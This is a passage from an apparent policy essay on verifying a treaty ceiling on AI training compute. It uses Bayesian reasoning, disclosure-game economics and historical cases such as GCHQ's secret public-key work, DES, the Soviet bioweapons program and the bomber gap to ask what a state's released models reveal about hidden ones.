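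For American companies, this reasoning is fairly convincing. The known delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months, and a secret lead of several years would be hard to explain. Yet both leading companies held back stronger models while they badly wanted revenue, so commercial pressure shortens the release gap but does not eliminate it.

This argument is harder to apply to State X. It holds only if whoever controls the model cares more about sales than secrecy, and a government that has broken an agreement may not. The government could compensate the developer for lost revenue. It could also use the model itself, for intelligence work or to speed up its own AI research, and get much of the benefit without selling it. Even a developer that wants sales could withhold its best model without losing much revenue, because a model slightly better than the competition may win most of the customers.

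Even if all of these conditions held, the argument would limit only the capability of hidden models, not the compute used to train them. Meta used a great deal of compute on Behemoth, but a model that disappoints its own developer has little commercial value, so the developer loses almost nothing by keeping it internal. State X could therefore hide a failed run above the ceiling with as little loss. That run would still violate the agreement, which limits the size of runs, and State X could learn enough from the failure to succeed the next time. Some negotiators might tolerate hidden failures, because a failed model is less dangerous than a successful one.

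To get a number from the economic argument, the other parties would have to decide how long a lead State X could afford to hide and how wasteful its training could be. Suppose they settle on a six-month lead, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. Comparison with the reference model then suggests that State X's public model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If State X were as inefficient as Grok 4 appears next to the Qwen model, the figure would be 100 times higher, or 3 × 10^26. A hidden model six months ahead would need at least three times as much compute as that. The result is about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, even though State X's public model most likely took a small fraction of the ceiling.

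## When the absence of a stronger model is evidence

State X's released models can't rule out a larger secret one. But if a year or two passes and nobody sees any sign of a stronger model, such as a release, a leak, an announcement or a scientific result that State X's public models couldn't have produced, that is evidence that there isn't one. How much it should reassure the other parties depends on how likely a hidden model would have been to come to light.

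### How much silence should change an estimate

If 100 of 1,000 states like State X have a hidden model stronger than anything they have released, an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance that State X has one at 10%. If outsiders discover 20% of hidden models, the 80 states whose models remain hidden will look just like the 900 that have none. The chance that a state with no known hidden model has one is then 80 in 980, or about 8%. If outsiders discover 90% of hidden models, the chance is 10 in 910, or about 1%.

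This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. If p is the starting probability of a hidden model and d is the chance that such a model would have shown itself, the probability after silence is

p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance that a hidden model would have shown itself | Silent states with a hidden model | All silent states | Chance of a hidden model after silence |
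|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that outsiders never wrongly conclude that a state is hiding a model. The result also depends on the starting probability. A suspicious rival that initially saw a 50% chance that State X was hiding a model would lower its estimate only to 44% if outsiders detected hidden models 20% of the time, and to 9% if they detected them 90% of the time. Two governments that both see no sign of a hidden model can therefore still disagree about whether State X has one.

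A long silence should count as stronger evidence against a hidden model than a short one, but the difference is smaller than simple arithmetic suggests. If every hidden model had a 5% chance of coming to light each month, two years of silence would lower the probability that a state has one from 10% to about 3%. Suppose instead that half of the states with hidden models are careless, with a 10% chance of exposure each month, and the other half are never exposed. The average chance in the first month is still 5%, but after two years of silence the probability is 5.7%, and it never falls below about 5.3%. This is because most of the careless states would have been caught within two years, so the states still hiding a model would mostly be the ones that are never exposed.

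The strength of this evidence also depends on what kind of model is missing. Suppose that 70 of the 100 hidden models are legal ones whose developers are delaying release, and that 90% of these come to light within a year. The other 30 come from training runs above the ceiling, and only 10% of those come to light. After a year of silence, the chance that State X has any hidden model has fallen from 10% to 3.6%, but the chance that it has an illegal one has only fallen from 3% to 2.9%. An observer who didn't separate the two would find the silence quite reassuring, even though it barely changes the chance of a violation.

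These rates are invented, and the known cases of withheld models are too biased a sample to estimate real ones. There are reasons to expect a low rate for a determined violator. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Running more benchmarks on State X's public model would not make testers any more likely to find a separate model on a closed network.

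### Why sellers reveal what they have

Since around 1980, economists have studied the similar problem of what a buyer should conclude when a seller says nothing about a product's quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box contains and can either state a minimum or say nothing. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee.

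A buyer who reads "at least six" on the label should conclude that the box holds exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller expects buyers to think this way and so labels each box with the true number. Grossman shows that this works even when the seller has no competitors.

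In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains the same result with students who can show employers their grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers assume that everyone else has an average of 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 gain by revealing theirs too. The average for the remaining students is then 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students with the lowest possible average have no reason to reveal it.

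Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything that matters to them.

AI companies that want customers are in much the same position as the apple seller. If a company claims to have the best coding model but won't let anyone test it, customers have good reason to doubt the claim. If all developers wanted customers and could prove their models' quality for free, they would almost always reveal a strong model, and not seeing one would be close to proof that it didn't exist.

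Proof is rarely free, though. Suppose each apple box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples with equal probability, and certifying a box costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then stay silent, because buyers assume an unlabelled box holds ten on average, and these sellers would be left with less than that after paying for certification. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this idea to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs what the sender gains.

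Showing a model requires an AI company to do safety work and risks letting rivals learn from the model's answers. A company with a mediocre model might not find this worthwhile, but a company with the best model in the world usually would. In a commercial market, the models that companies withhold for these reasons are therefore mostly weak ones, which matter least to a verifier.

### Why a treaty violator breaks the result

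Unravelling depends on the seller wanting to look good, but a state that has broken a compute ceiling wants to look weak. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that in many settings, contrary to the usual assumption, the sender would prefer not to reveal its type.

Suppose a tax inspector who charges for each apple is looking at the apple boxes. A seller could still prove that a box holds at least six apples by taking out six, but has no reason to. Sellers therefore say nothing, whether their boxes are full or empty. The inspector learns nothing from an unlabelled box and can only guess that it holds about 50 apples, the average for all boxes. This corresponds to the top row of the earlier table, in which a state never reveals a hidden model and silence leaves the probability at 10%.

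The seller's evidence is also one-sided. A state can prove that it has a model by letting others use it, but no demonstration proves that it lacks a better one. A strong state can pass for a weak one by showing a weaker model, so a weak state cannot distinguish itself from a strong state that is doing this.

Milgrom recognised that the original result relies on the assumption that buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that later work could drop this assumption by treating the amount of data as uncertain and impossible to check.

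*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies such a case. New hedge funds often trade with their own money before they accept outside investors. When a fund opens to outside investors, its manager shows them a trading record but can leave out the early months. Investors don't know when trading began, so however long the record is, they can't rule out earlier losses. Jiang finds that unravelling fails, as it does in several older models in which the sender can't prove a lack of evidence. Similarly, State X could show every model it trained up to last March, and foreign testers still wouldn't know whether it had trained another in April.

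If State X could easily prove that it had no stronger model, unravelling would run in the opposite direction. The states with the smallest programs would prove it first, to clear themselves. Those with slightly larger programs would follow, and the other parties would eventually assume the worst about any state that refused. Testing released models can't provide this proof, so State X's silence about other models doesn't amount to refusing to provide it.

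### When observers don't know whether there is anything to reveal

In the apple example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when disclosing it wouldn't hurt the business. One of his answers, as Smith explains it, is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. A manager with no news can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

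The same thing can happen with AI benchmarks. Suppose a company may or may not have tested its new model for hacking ability, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every score equally likely, and that customers want a high score. Customers who see no score can't tell whether the company skipped the test or did badly. The company publishes its score if it is above a cutoff T, and T must equal the score that customers expect from a silent company. If u is the chance that the company never ran the test, then

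T = [u × 50 + (1 − u) × (T ÷ 100) × (T ÷ 2)] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × (T ÷ 100)]

The top of the fraction combines companies that didn't run the test, whose models would score 50 on average, with companies that scored below T, whose average is half of T. The cutoff T is about 41 if there is a 50% chance that the company skipped the test, and 24 if there is a 10% chance. If customers are certain that the company ran the test, the cutoff drops to zero and every company publishes its score. Observers can therefore conclude more from silence when they are more confident that there is something to disclose.

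In Dye's model, customers can still learn something from a company's silence, because companies with good scores disclose them. State X, by contrast, gains from saying nothing if it has an illegal model, and the other parties don't know whether it has one. An innocent state has the same difficulty as the manager in Dye's model who has no news and can't prove it.

Independent evidence that State X could have trained a larger model would help the other parties interpret the absence of one. If they knew that State X had enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run and had used them heavily for months, they could reasonably ask what the chips had produced. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether State X withheld a larger model or never trained one.

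### What states do with secret capabilities

A company selling software nearly always wants to look strong, but a state sometimes wants to look weak. This is a central problem in the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides could avoid the costs by agreeing on a settlement that reflects their relative strength. States that disagree about who is stronger could in principle compare their private information and settle.

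Part of Fearon's answer is that states have incentives to misrepresent what they know. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions. It may also conceal its strength, because an opponent who knew about it could prepare. His example is Japan, which before its 1904 war with Russia could not have convinced the Russians of its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

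Fearon also shows why simple announcements don't help. In his model, one state can announce what it would fight to protect, and a second state then decides how much to demand from it. If a tough announcement led to smaller demands, the first state would make one whether or not it meant it, so the second state learns nothing. An announcement is informative only if it has consequences that would deter a bluffing state from making it.

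A statement by State X that it has no stronger model has the same weakness, since a compliant state and a violator would both make it. A signed declaration might be stronger evidence if State X would face severe consequences for a false one. But a violator faces those consequences only if someone discovers the hidden model, so the declaration's value as evidence depends on the probability of discovery, which also determines the value of silence as evidence.

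Secrecy also has a drawback, because a capability can't deter rivals who don't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter a nuclear attack but hasn't yet told anyone about it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes the general trade-off. If a state reveals a secret military capability, its rivals may find a way to counter it, but if the state conceals the capability, they won't take it into account.

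Most earlier researchers held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this is too simple for long peacetime rivalries. They conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the state could replace that capability and doubts that its rival could respond effectively. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how governments choose which new capabilities to show and when. A demonstration may therefore reflect the message a government wants to send more than the limits of what it can do.

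AI hacking shows how these conditions might apply. If State X reveals a software flaw, its rivals can fix it, and State X can no longer exploit it. If State X reveals only that it has a model that finds such flaws, it can still use the model to look for new ones. Green and Long's argument would then suggest that State X might boast about the model while hiding most of the flaws it had found.

A compute ceiling makes it much riskier for State X to show off an impressive model. The other parties could respond with an accusation, inspections or sanctions, and State X couldn't prevent this by building a replacement. By Green and Long's criteria, it should therefore conceal a model that it trained illegally, even one it would gladly show off if there were no agreement.

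Another risk is that a rival that thinks State X is close to a decisive lead will attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, claims that private information and states' inability to guarantee their future behaviour create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A government that took this risk seriously might hide even a legal model.

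### Motives to reveal or conceal an AI model

Money is the most obvious reason to release a strong model, but Chinese companies have published free weights for other reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that DeepSeek's open release in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the frontier than many people had thought. Other Chinese start-ups learned from the attention it received that a good open model could attract investors and staff. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models may also buy more from Chinese cloud companies.

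Webster gives another reason a company might publish its weights. Companies with few chips find it hard to serve many users while also training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own hardware. An open release could therefore be weak evidence of a chip shortage, though companies with plenty of chips also publish weights, and State X could do so to make its chip supply look smaller than it is.

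Deterrence motivates governments more than companies. A state may want its rivals to know that it could defend its networks or retaliate after a cyberattack. It can often show this by revealing a few results without releasing the model. Foreign experts can learn something from those results, but much less than they could by testing the model themselves.

Reasons for holding a model back include safety concerns, which delayed several American models in 2026, and the wish to keep rivals from copying it. In *Correspondence*, an exchange about secret military capabilities, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk that technology will spread. That risk is unusually high for AI because anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost.

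A model may also be more useful if it is kept secret, especially for espionage, because foreign targets won't know what to defend against. A state that has exceeded the ceiling has all of these reasons for secrecy, plus the fear of accusation. It can also get many of the benefits of a release from a weaker model, since a legal model nearly as good as the best foreign one would still bring in customers, staff and prestige.

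The absence of a stronger model is therefore better evidence against some kinds of hidden model than others. A verifier might reasonably assume a high chance that a strong commercial model from a company with no legal worries would appear within a year. The chance that the owner of a military or illegally trained model would choose to reveal it is probably close to zero, so the verifier has to rely on leaks and mistakes.

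### Whether China will close its strongest models

China's policy on open models was under debate throughout the second half of 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased concern in Beijing about protecting Chinese AI.

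The same day, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that researchers thought the security risks of open weights conflicted with a strategy that had helped China compete with the United States. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thought China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release.

About a week later, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Chinese policymakers have long demanded both development and security without settling which takes priority.

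Webster notes that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Since it didn't, he concludes that officials did not consider the risk of these models unacceptable. This is also an inference from something that didn't happen, and it is fairly strong because the government had the power to block the releases and a decision to do so would have been hard to miss.

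Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead Beijing to close the models, because the best ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity and the government already monitors online platforms closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely trigger. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, went further, arguing in October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

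On October 16, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

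The draft treats transferring a model differently from providing access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of publication.

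The government describes the changes as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. As written, they fall far short of a ban on open models. Foreigners would probably never have seen most of the defence systems on the prohibited list anyway. Companies' own caution may have a larger effect, as with DeepSeek's December policy of approving the release of weights separately from online access.

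If China did close its strongest models, a verifier would have to interpret their absence differently. Suppose a strong Chinese model, if one existed, had a 90% chance of being released within a year under the old policy and a 30% chance under the new one. If the verifier initially put the probability of a hidden model at 10%, a year without a release would lower it to about 1% under the old policy but only to about 7% under the new one. An observer who kept using the old rate would think Chinese AI had slowed down when only the publication policy had changed.

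A partial closure would do less damage, because foreign testers could still question any model that a company offered through an API.

### How using releases as evidence discourages them

Suppose State X told its accusers the truth, and better methods did let it stay under the ceiling. The next time its engineers build a strong model, State X may tell them to keep it in-house or release a weaker version.

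A compliant developer that expects such accusations will release a model only if

profit from release > chance of a false accusation × cost of the accusation

In an invented example, releasing a model would bring in $5 billion in profit, and a false accusation would cost $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. The developer should then withhold the model if the chance of an accusation exceeds 10%. Developers would withhold their best models first, because those look as if they took the most compute. This would be hardest on efficient developers, whose models make their training runs look larger than they were.

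This would also weaken the verifier's other evidence. Compliant states would have more hidden models, so the starting probability of finding one would rise, and strong models would be less likely to become known. New reference models, already scarce under a ceiling, would become scarcer. If the verifier reacted by treating the lack of a release as suspicious, a compliant state would risk an accusation whether it released its model or not.

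The effect may be modest for companies that earn billions of dollars from their models. It would also be smaller if verifiers accepted that a capable model rarely proves a violation, since there would be fewer accusations. But developers respond to the accusations they expect, and a rival government might make one for political reasons even if the technical evidence was weak.

Discouraging releases does have a benefit for the agreement. If State X can't sell an illegally trained model without attracting attention, it gains less by training one. The lost sales would be a stronger deterrent to a government that wanted money than to one that wanted a strategic advantage.

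## Past cases of hidden and exaggerated capability

If there are no reports of a hidden model, how strongly that suggests none exists depends on how likely such a model is to come to light, and nobody has measured that for AI. The four older cases below give some idea, because in each one outsiders eventually learned what a government or company could really do. Two concern discoveries in cryptography, one a Soviet weapons program that broke a treaty, and one a Soviet air display that made a bomber force look larger than it was. Secrets that have never been discovered can't be included, so these cases probably understate how long concealment can last.

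### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second, private key to decrypt those messages. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, a practical system based on it.

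Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had developed public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. James Ellis proposed "non-secret encryption" in an internal report in 1970. Clifford Cocks found an equivalent of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson developed what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1974. The Defense Department's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this work.

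GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997, when the agency released a paper claiming both discoveries by Ellis, who had died a few days earlier (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, the paper was the first of six from 1970 to 1987 that the agency published, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

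Anyone who judged by published research would have concluded in 1975 that nobody had public-key cryptography, and after 1976 that American academics had invented it. In fact, GCHQ had it first, though by only about six years for the general idea and four for RSA. The mistaken belief about who came first lasted more than 20 years, because the academics' rediscovery ended GCHQ's lead without revealing it. Similarly, if State X trained a model above the ceiling and foreign companies caught up two years later, the gap in capability would close, but the violation would stay hidden.

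GCHQ seems to have gained little from the discovery at first. Ellis wrote in December 1977 that people were only then considering possible applications of the method. An observer who had learned of the discovery in 1973 could easily have overestimated what the agency was able to do with it.

### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

IBM developed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. DES became a US national standard in 1977. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and every round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. The government published the whole algorithm, including the tables, but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in them. Many people suspected a trap door, a deliberate weakness that only the designers knew how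 to exploit.

The tables in fact made DES stronger. Coppersmith (1994), a former member of the IBM team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it.

In this attack, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the key into each message with an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which cancels out when the attacker compares the two:

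(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are matching parts of the two messages, and k is the part of the key that DES mixes into both. The attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages through the rounds without knowing the key. If a table often turns a certain input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can eventually use the pattern to work out part of the key. IBM limited this by designing the tables so that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference.

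After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM. Four years later, Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had already known about it. Biham and Shamir's attack on full DES needed about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

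Unlike GCHQ, IBM had released something that contained a trace of its secret. According to an encyclopaedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the tables resisted the new attack much better than random ones would have, which strongly suggested that the designers had known about it. Other researchers had already worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the tables. But until outsiders knew the attack, they couldn't tell what the rules were for, and many guessed the opposite of the truth. The weights of a released AI model might also contain signs of a training method that foreign researchers haven't discovered yet. Verifiers should therefore keep copies of old models and retest them as their own methods improve.

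The suspicion of the NSA had some basis. Although the agency helped protect DES against a secret attack, it also pushed for a key that was easier to guess. According to the same article, it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have.

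Coppersmith's disclosure also left open what else IBM knew. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and that Coppersmith chose not to answer.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's official records.

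At about the same time, Soviet leaders were expanding the program that the treaty banned. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new phase to about 1972. Soviet scientists were to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable for war than natural strains. By contrast, President Nixon had ended the US offensive program in November 1969.

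Outsiders could see mostly civilian science. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants. These other institutes and plants worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme was easier to hide than a bomber fleet because vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment.

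Some Western experts suspected a violation, but they did not learn the program's full scale until senior scientists defected. A 2019 presentation from CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre, identifies Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek as the two most important defectors. Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, defected in October 1989. Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in the autumn of 1992. A commonly repeated estimate is that the program was ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought, though it's unclear whether this refers to staff, sites or money.

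Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the program had violated the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials went back to describing it as purely defensive. The Soviet documents are still secret, and Zilinskas writes that none of the officers and officials who ran the program has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was offensive.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people on the civilian side. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the country's leaders made decisions, although some picked up details from military colleagues in relaxed moments. German intelligence had similarly learned about the earlier Soviet program by questioning prisoners during the Second World War, and some of what the prisoners said turned out to be wrong.

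Of the four cases, this one most resembles a secret training run by State X. A party to a treaty broke it on a large scale, in facilities with a plausible civilian purpose. Although thousands of people worked on the program, about 17 years passed before the first major defector exposed it. If half of all such programs came to light within 17 years, the chance of exposure would be about 4% a year. Two years without exposure would then lower a 10% suspicion of a secret program only to 9.3%. One case can't establish a rate, however, and an agreement with inspections might do considerably better at exposing violations than this convention, which had no inspectors.

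### The bomber gap

In the 1950s, parades and air displays were among the few occasions when foreigners could see Soviet weapons. At a 1955 display in Moscow, the Soviet Air Force flew the M-4, a heavy jet bomber that Western analysts called the Bison. It appeared nearly as capable as the American B-52.

According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history later published by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the same ten aircraft apparently circled round and passed the reviewing stand again in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Analysts then allowed for aircraft under repair or otherwise unavailable, and concluded that the Soviet Union could have up to 40 Bisons. It had probably built only the ten.

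In July, another display included three Tu-95 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber. Analysts concluded that a large build-up was under way. In 1954 they had expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, but by 1956 they expected about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. Americans began to worry about a "bomber gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

The forecast then fell almost as quickly as it had risen:

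| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers expected in 1960 |
|---|---|
| 1956 | about 800 |
| 1957 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–200 |
| February 1960 | 135 |

The 1956 figure comes from the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). John Eisenhower, the president's son, compared the next two, which include tankers, for the White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The last is from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers in service, plus 50 that it used as tankers, so the highest forecast was four or five times too high.

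The correction began with the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. This made a force of 100 very unlikely, since the bombers should have been at these bases, though the Soviet Union could still have had some Bisons elsewhere.

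By May 1957, CIA analysts thought operational units probably had 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears. The earlier projection for that summer had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. The analysts pointed out that figures based on observed deliveries should count as minimums.

The forecasts didn't come close to the truth until 1958, about three years after the flypast and nearly two after the U-2 photographs. Secrecy was part of the reason, since many of the CIA's analysts weren't allowed to see the photographs. When the agency gave out lower production figures in November 1956 without explaining where they came from, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to hold down military spending. The White House used the photographs privately to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s.

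Garthoff blames the error on poor information and wrong assumptions about what the Soviet military would want. Analysts also leaned towards the worst plausible case, because they thought underestimating the threat could bring defeat while overestimating it would only waste money. The Soviet Union had little interest in heavy bombers and soon concentrated on missiles. For much of the same period, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force. The flypast set off the scare, but most of the 800 projected bombers came from assumptions about future production.

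Better evidence about how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union had did not settle disagreements about how many it would have later. In February 1960, the US Army estimated the current force at 125 aircraft and the Air Force estimated it at 135, but for mid-1964 the Army expected 75 and the Air Force 200.

The same agencies also disagreed about why Soviet engineers tested very few intercontinental missiles for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it in large numbers. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly believed that the engineers had run into problems. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles in place, while a 1957 estimate had allowed for up to 500. A long pause in State X's releases could likewise mean that it is hiding a stronger model, or that its next model is failing, as Meta's Behemoth did.

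### Which bound each case threatens

Observers at the 1955 display thought they had seen 20 bombers and inferred a lower bound, that the Soviet Union had at least 20. The inference was valid, but they had counted some aircraft more than once. If they had been able to tell the aircraft apart, they would have counted ten, and "at least ten" would have been correct however many bombers the Soviet Union had elsewhere.

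Outsiders mistakenly treated what was publicly known about the abilities of GCHQ, IBM and the Soviet biologists as everything there was. They were inferring an upper bound on those abilities from a lack of evidence for more, and the inference failed because that evidence existed but was secret. None of these secrets would have made a lower bound wrong. When outsiders finally understood the DES tables, they could show that the designers had known at least one powerful attack in the 1970s, but not that this was the only one they knew.

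However, secret knowledge can also make the lower bound of a compute estimate too high. If State X had a training method ten times as efficient as any that foreign experts knew, the experts' minimum would be ten times too high. A small team at IBM found a method about 16 years before open researchers did. A lead that long seems unlikely in commercial AI, because AI researchers change jobs and publish more freely, but it is less clear that a closed state program would leak its methods at the same rate.

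The motive to exaggerate would also depend on timing. A state that has accepted a ceiling gains little from appearing to have broken it. While it was still negotiating the ceiling, though, State X might use an impressive demonstration to look stronger and get better terms.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Foreign testers can query a public model for months and repeat any test whose results look odd, so a trick like the 1955 flypast would be much harder to keep up. Each bomber passed overhead in seconds, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect one on the ground. The flypast is more like a demonstration run by the state.

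But testers could still count the same training run more than once. Suppose State X releases four specialised models, and testers correctly estimate that each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding these figures gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If State X made all four by lightly retraining one base model, however, the true total is only slightly above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, so counting them as two training runs would be the same mistake. When weights are downloadable, testers can often detect a shared base model by comparing the models' parameters.

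AI training is harder to hide than mathematics. Three people at GCHQ made their discoveries with no special buildings or equipment for a spy plane to photograph. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw about 70 megawatts. A site of that size needs large buildings, cooling and a power supply, so, like a bomber base, it has structures that a spy plane could photograph.

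The Soviet biological program shows why a verifier shouldn't rely on this too heavily. A verifier can see a building without knowing what happens inside it, and a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a forbidden model. Ideas that make training more efficient are also as easy to hide as any other mathematics. A verifier could therefore estimate State X's chip supply fairly well and still be wrong about how the state had used it.

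An AI model, like a secret method of attacking ciphers, can be useful to its owner without anyone else knowing it exists. State X could publish the model's scientific discoveries under the names of its own researchers. Foreign experts might notice an unusual run of good results, but they could explain it in other ways, just as many people explained the strange DES tables as a trap door.

The historical errors also lasted a very long time compared with how quickly AI improves. The shortest, the bomber gap, lasted about three years. At the rate METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that AI can handle would double ten times in three years, or grow about a thousandfold. That pace may not last, but even if progress were much slower, a correction that took about three years or more would probably come too late to stop State X from using what it had built.

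## Combining released models with other evidence in an agreement

State X can decide which models foreign testers see, but it can't make its chips run faster than their design allows. If inspectors know how many AI chips a state has and how long it has had them, they can calculate an upper bound on its compute without testing any model:

maximum compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

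Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The result covers internal models, the full versions of weakened ones, and failed runs, because the developer had to use the same chips for all of them.

### Estimating a site's chips from satellite images

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre without the owner's help. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. AI chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. They counted and measured the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw.

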